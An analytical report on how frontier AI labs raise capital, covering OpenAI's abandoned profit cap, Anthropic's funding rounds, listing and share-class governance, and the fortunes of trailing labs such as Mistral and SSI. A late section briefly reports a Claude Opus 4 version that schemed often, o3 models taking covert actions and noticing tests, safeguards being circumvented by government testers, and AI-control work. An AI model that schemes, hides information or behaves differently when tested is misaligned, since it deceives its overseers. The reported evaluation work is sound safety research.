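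Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His company xAI was pursuing an appeal there in the summer, but in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains. The verdict removed the most serious legal threat to OpenAI's new structure before its planned listing. It did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises to the donors of a charity, so other founders can learn little from it about whether the law allows them to turn a nonprofit lab into a company.

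### Why the cap failed

The cap had design faults. The first cap was such a high multiple that it would limit investors' returns only after an almost unheard-of success. OpenAI negotiated later caps in private, so the public could not check what the nonprofit was owed. The people who ran the company could also propose changing the cap whenever it became inconvenient, and OpenAI had from the start reserved the right to update its structure.

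These faults explain why the cap did so little, but a better cap would have run into the same need for capital. Each new investor's claim on profits came ahead of the nonprofit's. With a cap of seven times the investment, Microsoft's $13 billion, the $40 billion round of 2025 and the $122 billion round of 2026 would together have entitled investors to the first $1.2 trillion of profit. That is about what the company was worth in late 2026.

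OpenAI could have offered lower multiples, but not much lower. Suppose that an investor sees an even chance of losing everything and wants to earn 12% a year on average over five years. The successful outcome must then pay at least

1.12^5 / 0.5 ≈ 3.5 times the investment

Even with returns capped at 3.5 times the money invested, investors could have taken more than $600 billion from the three investments before the nonprofit received its share. A profit cap suits a lab that raises a few billion dollars once, but it works badly for one that has to raise a larger amount every year. OpenAI still has to do so, with a forecast cash burn of $45 billion for 2026.

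Altman gave another reason in 2025, saying the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate. Investors who could buy ordinary shares in a rival had less reason to accept a limit from OpenAI. This claim about competition for money fits the capital argument's fourth premise well.

Growing capital needs are therefore the best explanation for the end of the cap. They are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's turn toward commerce, because OpenAI released ChatGPT, began charging for it and took Microsoft's $10 billion while the cap was in force. The cap determined who would eventually receive the profits. It gave nobody a reason to refuse a product launch, and investors who could earn seven times their investment still wanted OpenAI to grow.

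The nonprofit's control mattered more for safety than the profit cap did, and that control had already failed in 2023. Investors' behavior in 2025 also suggests that it was weak. They had demanded an end to it, but once they got ordinary shares with no cap, they invested another $122 billion within months, even though the Foundation still appoints every director. They may have decided that a power that had already failed once was not worth the effort of removing.

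Two state attorneys general made OpenAI, a company worth $500 billion, keep its nonprofit in charge, and investors still funded it. This showed that someone other than an investor can change the terms, but the attorneys general had that leverage only because OpenAI had started as a charity. They could not take away the staff's ability to leave, which had defeated the board in 2023. OpenAI's employees now hold uncapped shares, so they would have even more to lose if the Foundation dismissed a chief executive whom investors liked.

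## How Anthropic raised its money and justified it

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI under its capped-profit structure. When they set up Anthropic in 2021, they did not cap investors' returns but tried to limit investors' control over the company.

### Where the money came from

The table lists Anthropic's main deals. The company published no valuations before 2025, so the earlier ones rest on press reports.

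| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | – | Jaan Tallinn | Research and prototypes of reliable, steerable AI |
| April 2022 | $580 million | – | Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX | Large-scale experiments on the safety of big models |
| Early 2023 | About $300 million | About $3 billion | Google | Computing on Google's cloud |
| May 2023 | $450 million | About $4.1 billion | Spark Capital | Developing Claude and similar systems |
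| September–October 2023 | Up to $6 billion | – | Amazon ($4 billion), Google ($2 billion) | Training on Amazon's cloud and chips |
| Early 2024 | About $750 million | About $18.4 billion | Menlo Ventures | – |
| November 2024 | $4 billion | – | Amazon | Training on Amazon's chips |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | New models, computing, safety research, expansion abroad |
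| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed | Capacity for business customers, safety research, expansion abroad |
| November 2025 | Up to $15 billion | About $350 billion | Nvidia, Microsoft | Announced with a $30 billion order for Microsoft's cloud |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | Research, products and infrastructure |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter and others | – |
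| November 2026 | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Public investors and seven business partners | Computing to train models |

The rows overlap slightly, because the February 2026 round included some of the money that Nvidia and Microsoft had promised in November.

Most of the money in the first two rounds came from people who worried about AI risk. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had funded research on existential risks for years. Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Together the two rounds raised $704 million, about 0.3% of the $259 billion Anthropic had raised by the end of the listing. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so nobody knows how much more it would have given. But even a sympathetic billionaire was funding a research lab at its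 2022 scale, and Anthropic's computing bill exceeded $704 million within two years.

Anthropic was already trying to take money without giving up control. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024, which changed Anthropic's shareholders without adding any directors to its board.

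Anthropic's stated uses for the money also changed. In 2021 and 2022 it promised investors research and experiments. By September 2025 it was promising capacity for business customers, with safety research further down the list. In GIC's *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025), ICONIQ's Divesh Makan still presented the investment as an endorsement of the founders' principles, saying it "reflects our belief in their values". He also praised the company's "relentless focus on customers". An investor can sincerely hold both views while Claude's reputation for reliability is helping to sell it, so we can't tell from his comments which one he would give up first.

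### The forecast that the leaders would be out of reach

In March 2023, Anthropic justified building frontier models mainly by the need to study them, but a few weeks later it made a commercial case to investors. TechCrunch obtained a presentation for the funding round that closed that May and described it in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. It thought such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

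Anthropic underestimated how much it would raise. By the end of 2024, investors had promised it about $11 billion, more than twice its target. Its operating costs for that year alone were about $3.4 billion.

The forecast about the lead has not come true so far. It implied that Anthropic, which trained some of the best models of 2025 and 2026, would by now be pulling away from its rivals. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In May 2026, open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Musk founded xAI a few months after the presentation, and by 2025 it was spending about $500 million on Grok 4, a model close to the frontier.

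The forecast has two points in its favor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the leading labs in 2023 and still were in late 2026, so few companies have broken into the group. And the "subsequent cycles" are the models that come after 2026, which nobody has seen yet. Anthropic still holds a version of this belief, and it underlies the company's plan to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic now expects the leaders to pull too far ahead to be caught at a later date, but it has the same reason to hurry.

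The forecast makes the capital argument much more urgent. If the leaders of one particular year win for good, almost any amount of spending is justified to be among them, whereas a lab that could always catch up later would lose only some customers by falling behind for a year. Any company that believes the forecast therefore has a reason to race, including rivals that read about it in the press. The forecast is in tension with Anthropic's March 2023 statement that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

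### What Anthropic said about pushing the frontier

In that March essay, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable and was careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing. It had held back the first Claude in 2022. That decision set Anthropic back, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won hundreds of millions of users.

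In March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its competitors, including GPT-4, on most of the common tests. Some people in the AI safety community were surprised. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic in 2021, said he had understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen said a conversation with Amodei in late 2022 had left him with a similar impression. He thought Anthropic would build the strongest models for its own research but release only its second-best, and wait for another lab to go first.

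Anthropic's defenders reply that it never made such a promise in public, and no one has shown that it did. The 2023 essay describes what the company wanted and generally did, and it already allowed for some releases. The critics rely on two men's recollections of private talks, but the two recalled much the same thing, and both had reason to listen carefully. Amodei probably described an intention that his listeners took as a commitment.

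By 2026 Anthropic's strategy was to use AI to speed up AI research, which is hard to reconcile with not wishing to accelerate progress. The kindest reading is that circumstances had changed, because once several labs were releasing frontier models, Anthropic's restraint would have slowed the field much less than in 2022. A harsher reading is that Anthropic held back only while it had little revenue to lose. The dates fit both readings, since competition and revenue came at the same time. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it.

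### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's theory of influence a "race to the top". He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that when Anthropic is first to adopt a good safety practice, other labs copy it because staff and customers start asking why they haven't. Anthropic then loses its advantage, he said, but the whole industry is safer. His standard example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's 2023 pledge to strengthen safeguards as its models grew more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a similar framework within eight months.

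A rival has little reason to copy a small lab with no customers, so on this theory Anthropic needs customers, famous products and researchers whom others want to hire, as well as a frontier model. Unlike the need to study big models, this is an argument for a large business. It doesn't fully establish the growth claim, because a lab half the size might be influential enough.

How well it works depends on whether rivals copy practices that put them at a disadvantage. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so the eight-month response is fairly weak evidence. Rivals also copy whatever makes money, and if Anthropic's commercial success persuades other labs to spend more on coding models, Anthropic is spreading commercial competition as well as safety practices. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, says OpenAI's and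 Anthropic's models have become much more cautious about dangerous questions, but worries that the companies may reconsider as Chinese open models that answer almost anything win customers.

### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic's decision to take money from Gulf states is the clearest case of the capital argument overriding an earlier scruple. In 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's stake in the company on national security grounds. In July 2025, WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would now seek investment from the region. He wrote that easily $100 billion or more was available there, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business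 on.

Less than two months later, the Qatar Investment Authority took part in the $13 billion round, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Amodei said he wanted purely financial investments that gave investors no influence. He also recognized the risk that a company expecting more money from a government will hesitate to criticize it. Pfeffer and Salancik would predict this pressure even from a shareholder without a vote.

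The memo is good evidence for part of the capital argument, since Amodei was explaining an unpopular decision to his own staff rather than selling shares. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic had no choice, because the September round was so oversubscribed that the company could probably have left Qatar out and still met its original target.

Anthropic has also become less willing to describe a conflict between its two aims. In 2023 it called its position "a balancing act". In its draft listing documents, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it describes a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". Some of this change comes from comparing an essay with a sales document.

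### The November 2026 listing

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The public version followed on 26 October. On 18 November the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had advertised, in a sale that raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold 956.4 million of those shares. Its seven co-founders sold the other 23.6 million and kept the proceeds, about $2 billion.

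Reports of the total differ because they count different shares. A private placement, in which Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven business partners at the same $83, is not part of the $81.3 billion. The banks that managed the sale also had an option to buy 147 million more shares, and they used all of it. The final figures come from Anthropic's announcement on 20 November, and the $107.3 billion from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*:

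| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $79.4 billion | Anthropic's own shares in the original public sale |
| $81.3 billion | The original public sale, including the founders' shares |
| $93.5 billion | The public sale with the banks' extra shares |
| $107.3 billion | The original public sale and the private placement |
| $119.5 billion | Everything |

Of the $119.5 billion, Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the amount after fees at about $117 billion, citing the final prospectus. That is nearly $38 billion more than the $79.4 billion from the original public sale, and it gives Anthropic more time. Assuming again that its revenue and other costs stay at their autumn 2026 levels until the end of 2030, Anthropic would have about $44 billion left after paying its commitments, compared with about $6 billion with the original sale alone.

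Some of the new money replaces money that Anthropic could have borrowed. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the placement, and Zinner reports that this halved the financing Anthropic could later request from Google, to $10 billion. Nvidia also bought $10 billion, and Broadcom about $1 billion. The other buyers were AMD, Micron, Microsoft and an investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

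Orders reached nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. According to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026), the first trade on 19 November was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. The shares touched $115.10 and closed at $97.17. At the closing price, Anthropic's public shares would have brought in about $15.6 billion more. By the next evening the shares were at $88.91, a fifth below the first trade.

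### Shares with and without votes

Anthropic's fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion counts five classes of share, but only two of them give their owners a claim on the company's value. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and the prospectus, they work as follows:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
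| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Google cannot vote its Class N shares, but they generally convert to voting Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. The seven founders decide how to vote the Class F share by majority, with one vote each, according to Financial Express. Four of them can therefore outvote every other shareholder on general matters. Based on the holdings Anthropic disclosed, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company.

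Many technology founders have kept control with special shares. Anthropic differs in splitting that control among seven people and in having a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust created in 2023, appoint four of its seven directors. The founders effectively choose the other three.

The trust did not get its majority on the board until 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the question. Kingston answers "kinda" when he considers whether the trust really elects most of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account of the company's legal documents, shows that one of the trust's four seats was vacant again in early October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive broke ties under the rules at the time, so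 Amodei's side could have won an even split on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

### Who can overrule whom

Public shareholders cannot overrule the founders in an ordinary vote, and neither group can remove the directors whom the trust elects. The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei or stop a model release, but it can replace its four directors with people who would, and four of the board's seven votes are enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board used the same kind of power in November 2023.

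The founders have a way around the trust. Dissolving it takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR that was copied on Head Topics. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a risky model, the founders and employees could ally to "neutralize" the trust's control. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The founders' 50.1% presumably doesn't count in the shareholder vote, because if it did they wouldn't need that help. The employees' Class E shares presumably do count.

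Requiring unanimity protects the trust, because any one founder could save it. The employees are a weaker safeguard. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each. A safety decision that cut the share price by a fifth would together cost them about $46 billion. OpenAI's employees had much less at stake when they threatened to leave in 2023, and they had no formal vote on the board that had dismissed Altman.

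Anthropic's seven founders each hold shares worth about $20 billion, but all have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These pledges weaken the motive of personal gain, but the founders still have a reason to want growth, because a more valuable company would let them give away more.

Outside investors lost formal power when Anthropic listed. Before that, holders of its voting preferred shares elected one director, and a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to the law paper discussed by Fortune (2026). The paper still rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors labs' safety practices, had earlier complained that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust under terms no outsider had seen. Ending the trust now requires the founders' consent,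 so investors can no longer do it by themselves.

Anthropic raised more in its listing than any company ever had, and gave its investors less say than before. This does not fit easily with a simple version of the capital argument, in which a lab gives up some independence each time it raises money. However, Anthropic was able to get those terms because it had grown fast.

The arrangement is also meant to outlast the founders. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its majority, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on, though he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic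 Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026), doubts the trust will matter much after the listing, because the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions.

Public benefit status changes less than it may seem to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had a duty to accept his offer because it was so far above the company's value, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests and refuse. But the law gives them wide discretion over how to weigh those interests, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the requirement, so people harmed by a model cannot. Two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it had begun as a charity, which Anthropic never was.

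### What Anthropic told the buyers

Anthropic warned buyers fairly plainly that its governance could sometimes conflict with its financial interests, even over the long run, and lower the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times. It said it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that their voting power will not shrink as the company issues more stock. Anthropic also asks buyers to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms", according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*.

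Michael Hiltzik is skeptical in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for benefiting humanity, and contrasts them with its admission that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". He also objects that public shareholders have no voice and must trust the founders to do the right thing. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, similarly says that the founders and the trust hold the power, and everyone else can only decide whether to believe them.

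Because Anthropic warned shareholders that it might delay a model, they will find it hard to claim that it misled them if a delay lowers the share price. Anthropic will also find it hard to blame them if it releases a model too early, since they bought $93.5 billion of shares knowing that they could not stop it from waiting.

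## What happens to labs that fall behind the frontier

If the capital argument is right, a lab that falls behind the leading group loses its funding (premise 4) and its influence over AI safety (premise 1). Several well-known labs have dropped out of that group or never joined it, and what happened to them varies more than the argument suggests.

### Labs that sold their teams

Between March and August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the founders of a smaller lab, paid to license its technology, and left it as a separate company. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* suggests that Microsoft may have structured its deal this way to avoid the antitrust review that comes with an acquisition. A fourth lab, Stability AI, found no such partner and needed a rescue.

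| Lab | Money raised | Deal in 2024 | Who left | Its models afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | $1.3 billion in 2023 | $650 million from Microsoft | Co-founders and most of the 70 staff | Sold to businesses, then a new consumer product |
| Adept | $414 million | License to Amazon | Founders and about two-thirds of staff | Small remaining company |
| Character.AI | $193 million | $2.7 billion from Google | Founders and about a fifth of staff | Replaced by open models |
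| Stability AI | About $100 million by 2022 | About $80 million from new investors | Chief executive and lead researchers | Still makes image and audio models |

Investors came out of the first three deals surprisingly well. Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Greylock, Dragoneer and some other Inflection investors were to get 1.5 times their money. At that rate, $650 million covers only about $430 million of investment, so the other investors must have settled for less or relied on the shares they kept. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that Adept's investors roughly got their money back. Character.AI's investors received about two and a half times the last share price, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

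The founders kept much of their influence, and some gained more. Inflection's Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, which Lockwood (2026) describes in *Microsoft AI* as the company's frontier model lab. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI co-leads Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2026). GeekWire reported that Adept's David Luan joined a new Amazon team working on artificial general intelligence.

The lab stopped being an independent decision-maker. For a safety-motivated lab, this would be the serious loss, because a board, a charter or a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would not move to Microsoft with the staff.

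### Why they gave up

A weak model was not the obvious cause in any of these cases. Less than two weeks before the Microsoft deal, Inflection said its newest model came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Its chatbot, Pi, had about six million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Suleyman told Bloomberg that Inflection had not found an effective business model, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had little interest in Inflection's products, so it was paying for the people and the technology.

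Character.AI, by contrast, had very popular chatbots, but its subscriptions came nowhere near covering its costs, according to a Verge column copied on techyes. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that frontier training had become "insanely expensive" and very hard to finance on even a large start-up's budget. In remarks quoted by EM360Tech, he also described a split between staff who wanted to train the best models and staff who wanted to build the product. The company chose the product and switched to models such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

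Stopping model training does not remove the dangers of a lab's product, and giving up the frontier did not make Character.AI safer. Families sued the company over harm to teenagers who had used its chatbots, including suicides, and it settled with them in January 2026.

Adept's founders made a similar choice. They said carrying on would have meant focusing much of their attention on raising money for models instead of building software agents.

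Of the labs discussed here, Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, came closest to an ordinary business failure. In early 2024 it was reportedly earning less than $5 million a quarter, losing more than $30 million, and owing its suppliers nearly $100 million. As part of a rescue, the suppliers reportedly forgave that debt and released the company from $300 million in promised future spending. This is a small precedent for the much larger question of what Google or Amazon would do if Anthropic could not pay them.

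These labs mostly lacked revenue. The price of capital then turned that shortage into a crisis, because a lab with few sales can survive when training is cheap but not when it is expensive. This fits the revenue claim well but gives less support to the idea that investors abandon a lab because its model has fallen behind, since Inflection's model was not far behind.

### xAI and the value of owning the computers

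Elon Musk's xAI had no trouble raising money. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. A month later Musk merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI was then burning about $1 billion a month, according to ChatAI's *SpaceX Acquires Elon Musk’s AI Startup xAI* (2026), so the January round alone would have covered 20 months at that rate.

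Costs were about to rise, though. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* puts SpaceX's capital spending on AI at $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Very few stand-alone labs could raise that much every quarter. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so he could give xAI a richer parent without persuading an outside buyer.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have so far overshadowed xAI's Grok, according to KSL. SpaceX's AI division nevertheless took in $7.6 billion in the quarter, mostly by renting computing capacity to other developers. If Anthropic is the unnamed customer in SpaceX's accounts, it accounted for about two-thirds of that revenue. The division's data centers stayed valuable even though its model did not lead. xAI's computers now help Anthropic move faster, so a lab that falls behind does not necessarily slow the race.

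### Surviving without the lead

Mistral, in Paris, has never led the field and has raised a small fraction of what the leaders have. PitchBook put its total funding at about $4 billion in June 2026, against $186 billion for OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. In September, Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, nearly double its valuation a year before. It expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion this year, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*.

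Toronto-based Cohere sells to businesses and governments. It had $240 million of annual recurring revenue at the end of 2025, according to Inc. Russia. In October 2026, Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, and said that its recurring revenue had grown 165% in a year. If revenue was no higher in September 2025 than in December 2025, it cannot have been much above $640 million in September 2026. The valuation is roughly US$25 billion, or about 40 times revenue, while Anthropic's buyers paid 18.5 times revenue.

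Investors fund labs that trail the frontier, and at generous valuations. They still want growth, which both companies have, so that half of premise 4 holds.

These labs sell independence from American and Chinese suppliers instead of a technical lead. This has become easier to sell. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* mentions a temporary export ban on Anthropic's security models earlier in 2026, and a European bank or ministry might reasonably worry about another.

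Governments have also funded these labs. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's round. Luxembourg also invested. The Canadian government has put money into Cohere. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose* reports that the Canadian and German governments also supported Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, a German lab that had already given up on competing with large models of its own. This government support counts against premise 3, which says that only private investors and customers will pay. But the sums are small compared with Anthropic's, and the governments were paying for national capacity, so it's not clear that they would pay for caution.

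A trailing lab also cannot stop training new models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that customers want to be sure they will have better models in a year, and that Mistral can promise this only by training its own. He also told the Financial Times that the new funding would give Mistral about as much compute as the Chinese labs have.

### Money before products

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the hardest case for the claim that labs need revenue to stay at the frontier. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September and at $30 billion a few months later, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*.

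FutureSearch (2026) found that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had published no model, product or paper in the 29 months to 14 November 2026. SSI has roughly 50 people and has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the total at $7 billion.

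A safety-motivated lab can therefore raise billions of dollars without customers. OpenAI and Anthropic once did the same, but neither kept it up for long. SSI plans to increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), so its costs are about to rise steeply. All the money it has raised would pay for about two months of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget. Investors are also betting on Sutskever personally, and few other founders helped invent the field.

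Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has a product called Tinker, which helps developers adapt existing models to narrower tasks. In September 2026 the lab was seeking $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to The Information, as cited in Dina (2026), *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. In early November a $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation was close to completion, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). By then a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

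### The failures nobody records

All of these labs raised at least $100 million, which is why journalists wrote about them. Labs that failed to raise their first $5 million got no coverage, and nobody has counted them, so the visible cases probably make falling behind look less damaging than it is. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, so Google had a reason to pay for his return. A less famous team with an equally good model might have got nothing.

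The timing was also lucky, because in 2024 three of the richest companies in the world urgently needed more AI researchers. A lab that fell behind when investors had lost interest in AI would face much weaker demand.

### Influence without a frontier model

Influence, which Premise 1 treats as one thing, has at least four parts: access to the newest models for research, power over industry norms, the attention of governments, and the ability to attract researchers. Organizations that train no frontier models have done well on some of these, and their experience is the best evidence of how much a lab would lose by falling behind.

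Staff at a frontier lab can study a model during training and change how it is trained. Outsiders can study only what the lab shares, though that can be a lot. In early 2025 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception. Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing that version, even internally, because it schemed so often. Anthropic published the advice and attributed much of the behavior to a fault it had since corrected.

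In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported on training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. In Apollo's tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that drop may not carry over to ordinary use, because the retrained model was also more likely to notice that it was being tested. Apollo could design the tests but needed OpenAI to retrain the model.

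The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also changed what labs do. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had restructured Claude's safeguards because the institute and its American counterpart had found a way around them that was too general to patch.

All this access is at the labs' discretion. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examine the model's reasoning. But OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Anthropic's 2026 promise to accept outside evaluators should make access harder to withdraw there.

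Outsiders have influenced norms more than premise 1 predicts. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic thanked it at the time. The policy is Amodei's standard example of the race to the top. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks. But a lab had to adopt such a policy first before rivals and legislators took up the idea, and it's hard to say whether METR's contribution or the lab's was scarcer.

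Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that doesn't train frontier models, promoted an approach called AI control. This approach assumes that a model might be working against its developers and looks for monitoring that would stop it from doing harm anyway. Google DeepMind included this kind of protection in its safety plan of April 2025.

Governments listen to frontier labs partly because those labs can sell them useful services, as Anthropic has to the Pentagon. Evaluators get governments' attention through expert advice. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, brought together more than 100 experts to advise governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who does not run a frontier lab, chaired it, and the UK AI Security Institute provided its staff.

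Governments also listen to trailing labs, though not necessarily about safety. In July 2025 Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of its AI Act for two years. An evaluator with early access to GPT-5 probably knew more about the model's dangers than Mistral did, but governments listened to Mistral because it was an employer and a national champion.

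Frontier labs' clearest advantage is in hiring. NPR estimated that the average Anthropic employee has $44 million in equity, far more than a nonprofit or a civil service can pay. The UK institute does have some experienced people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 it also started a £15 million fund for alignment research elsewhere. But even a well-funded lab near the frontier can't be sure of keeping its staff. Thinking Machines lost a third of its team while investors were offering it a $40 billion valuation.

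### How far behind is too far

Suppose that half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes on research and development. On the earlier estimates of what a follower pays, this would be the first year's bill:

| Distance behind the leader | Share of the leader's budget | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 38–48% | $9.5–12 billion |
| One year | 6–11% | $1.4–2.8 billion |

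Mistral's €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) would cover a year at the longer distance behind the frontier, but not a second year if the cost tripled along with the leading lab's budget. Mistral would then have to raise more money or pay with revenue, and it is trying to do both.

Free models set a tighter limit than cost does on how far a lab can fall behind. A lab that trails by more than about four months is selling something less capable than the open-weight models its customers could download. A lab that offers only capability would probably start losing customers around then, and investors soon after. Mistral and Cohere can trail further because their customers also pay for location, privacy and support. It seems they could survive being a year behind, and perhaps more, as long as their revenue keeps growing. SSI shows that a famous founder can raise money even when the lab's distance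 from the frontier is unknown, but only until investors want to see results.

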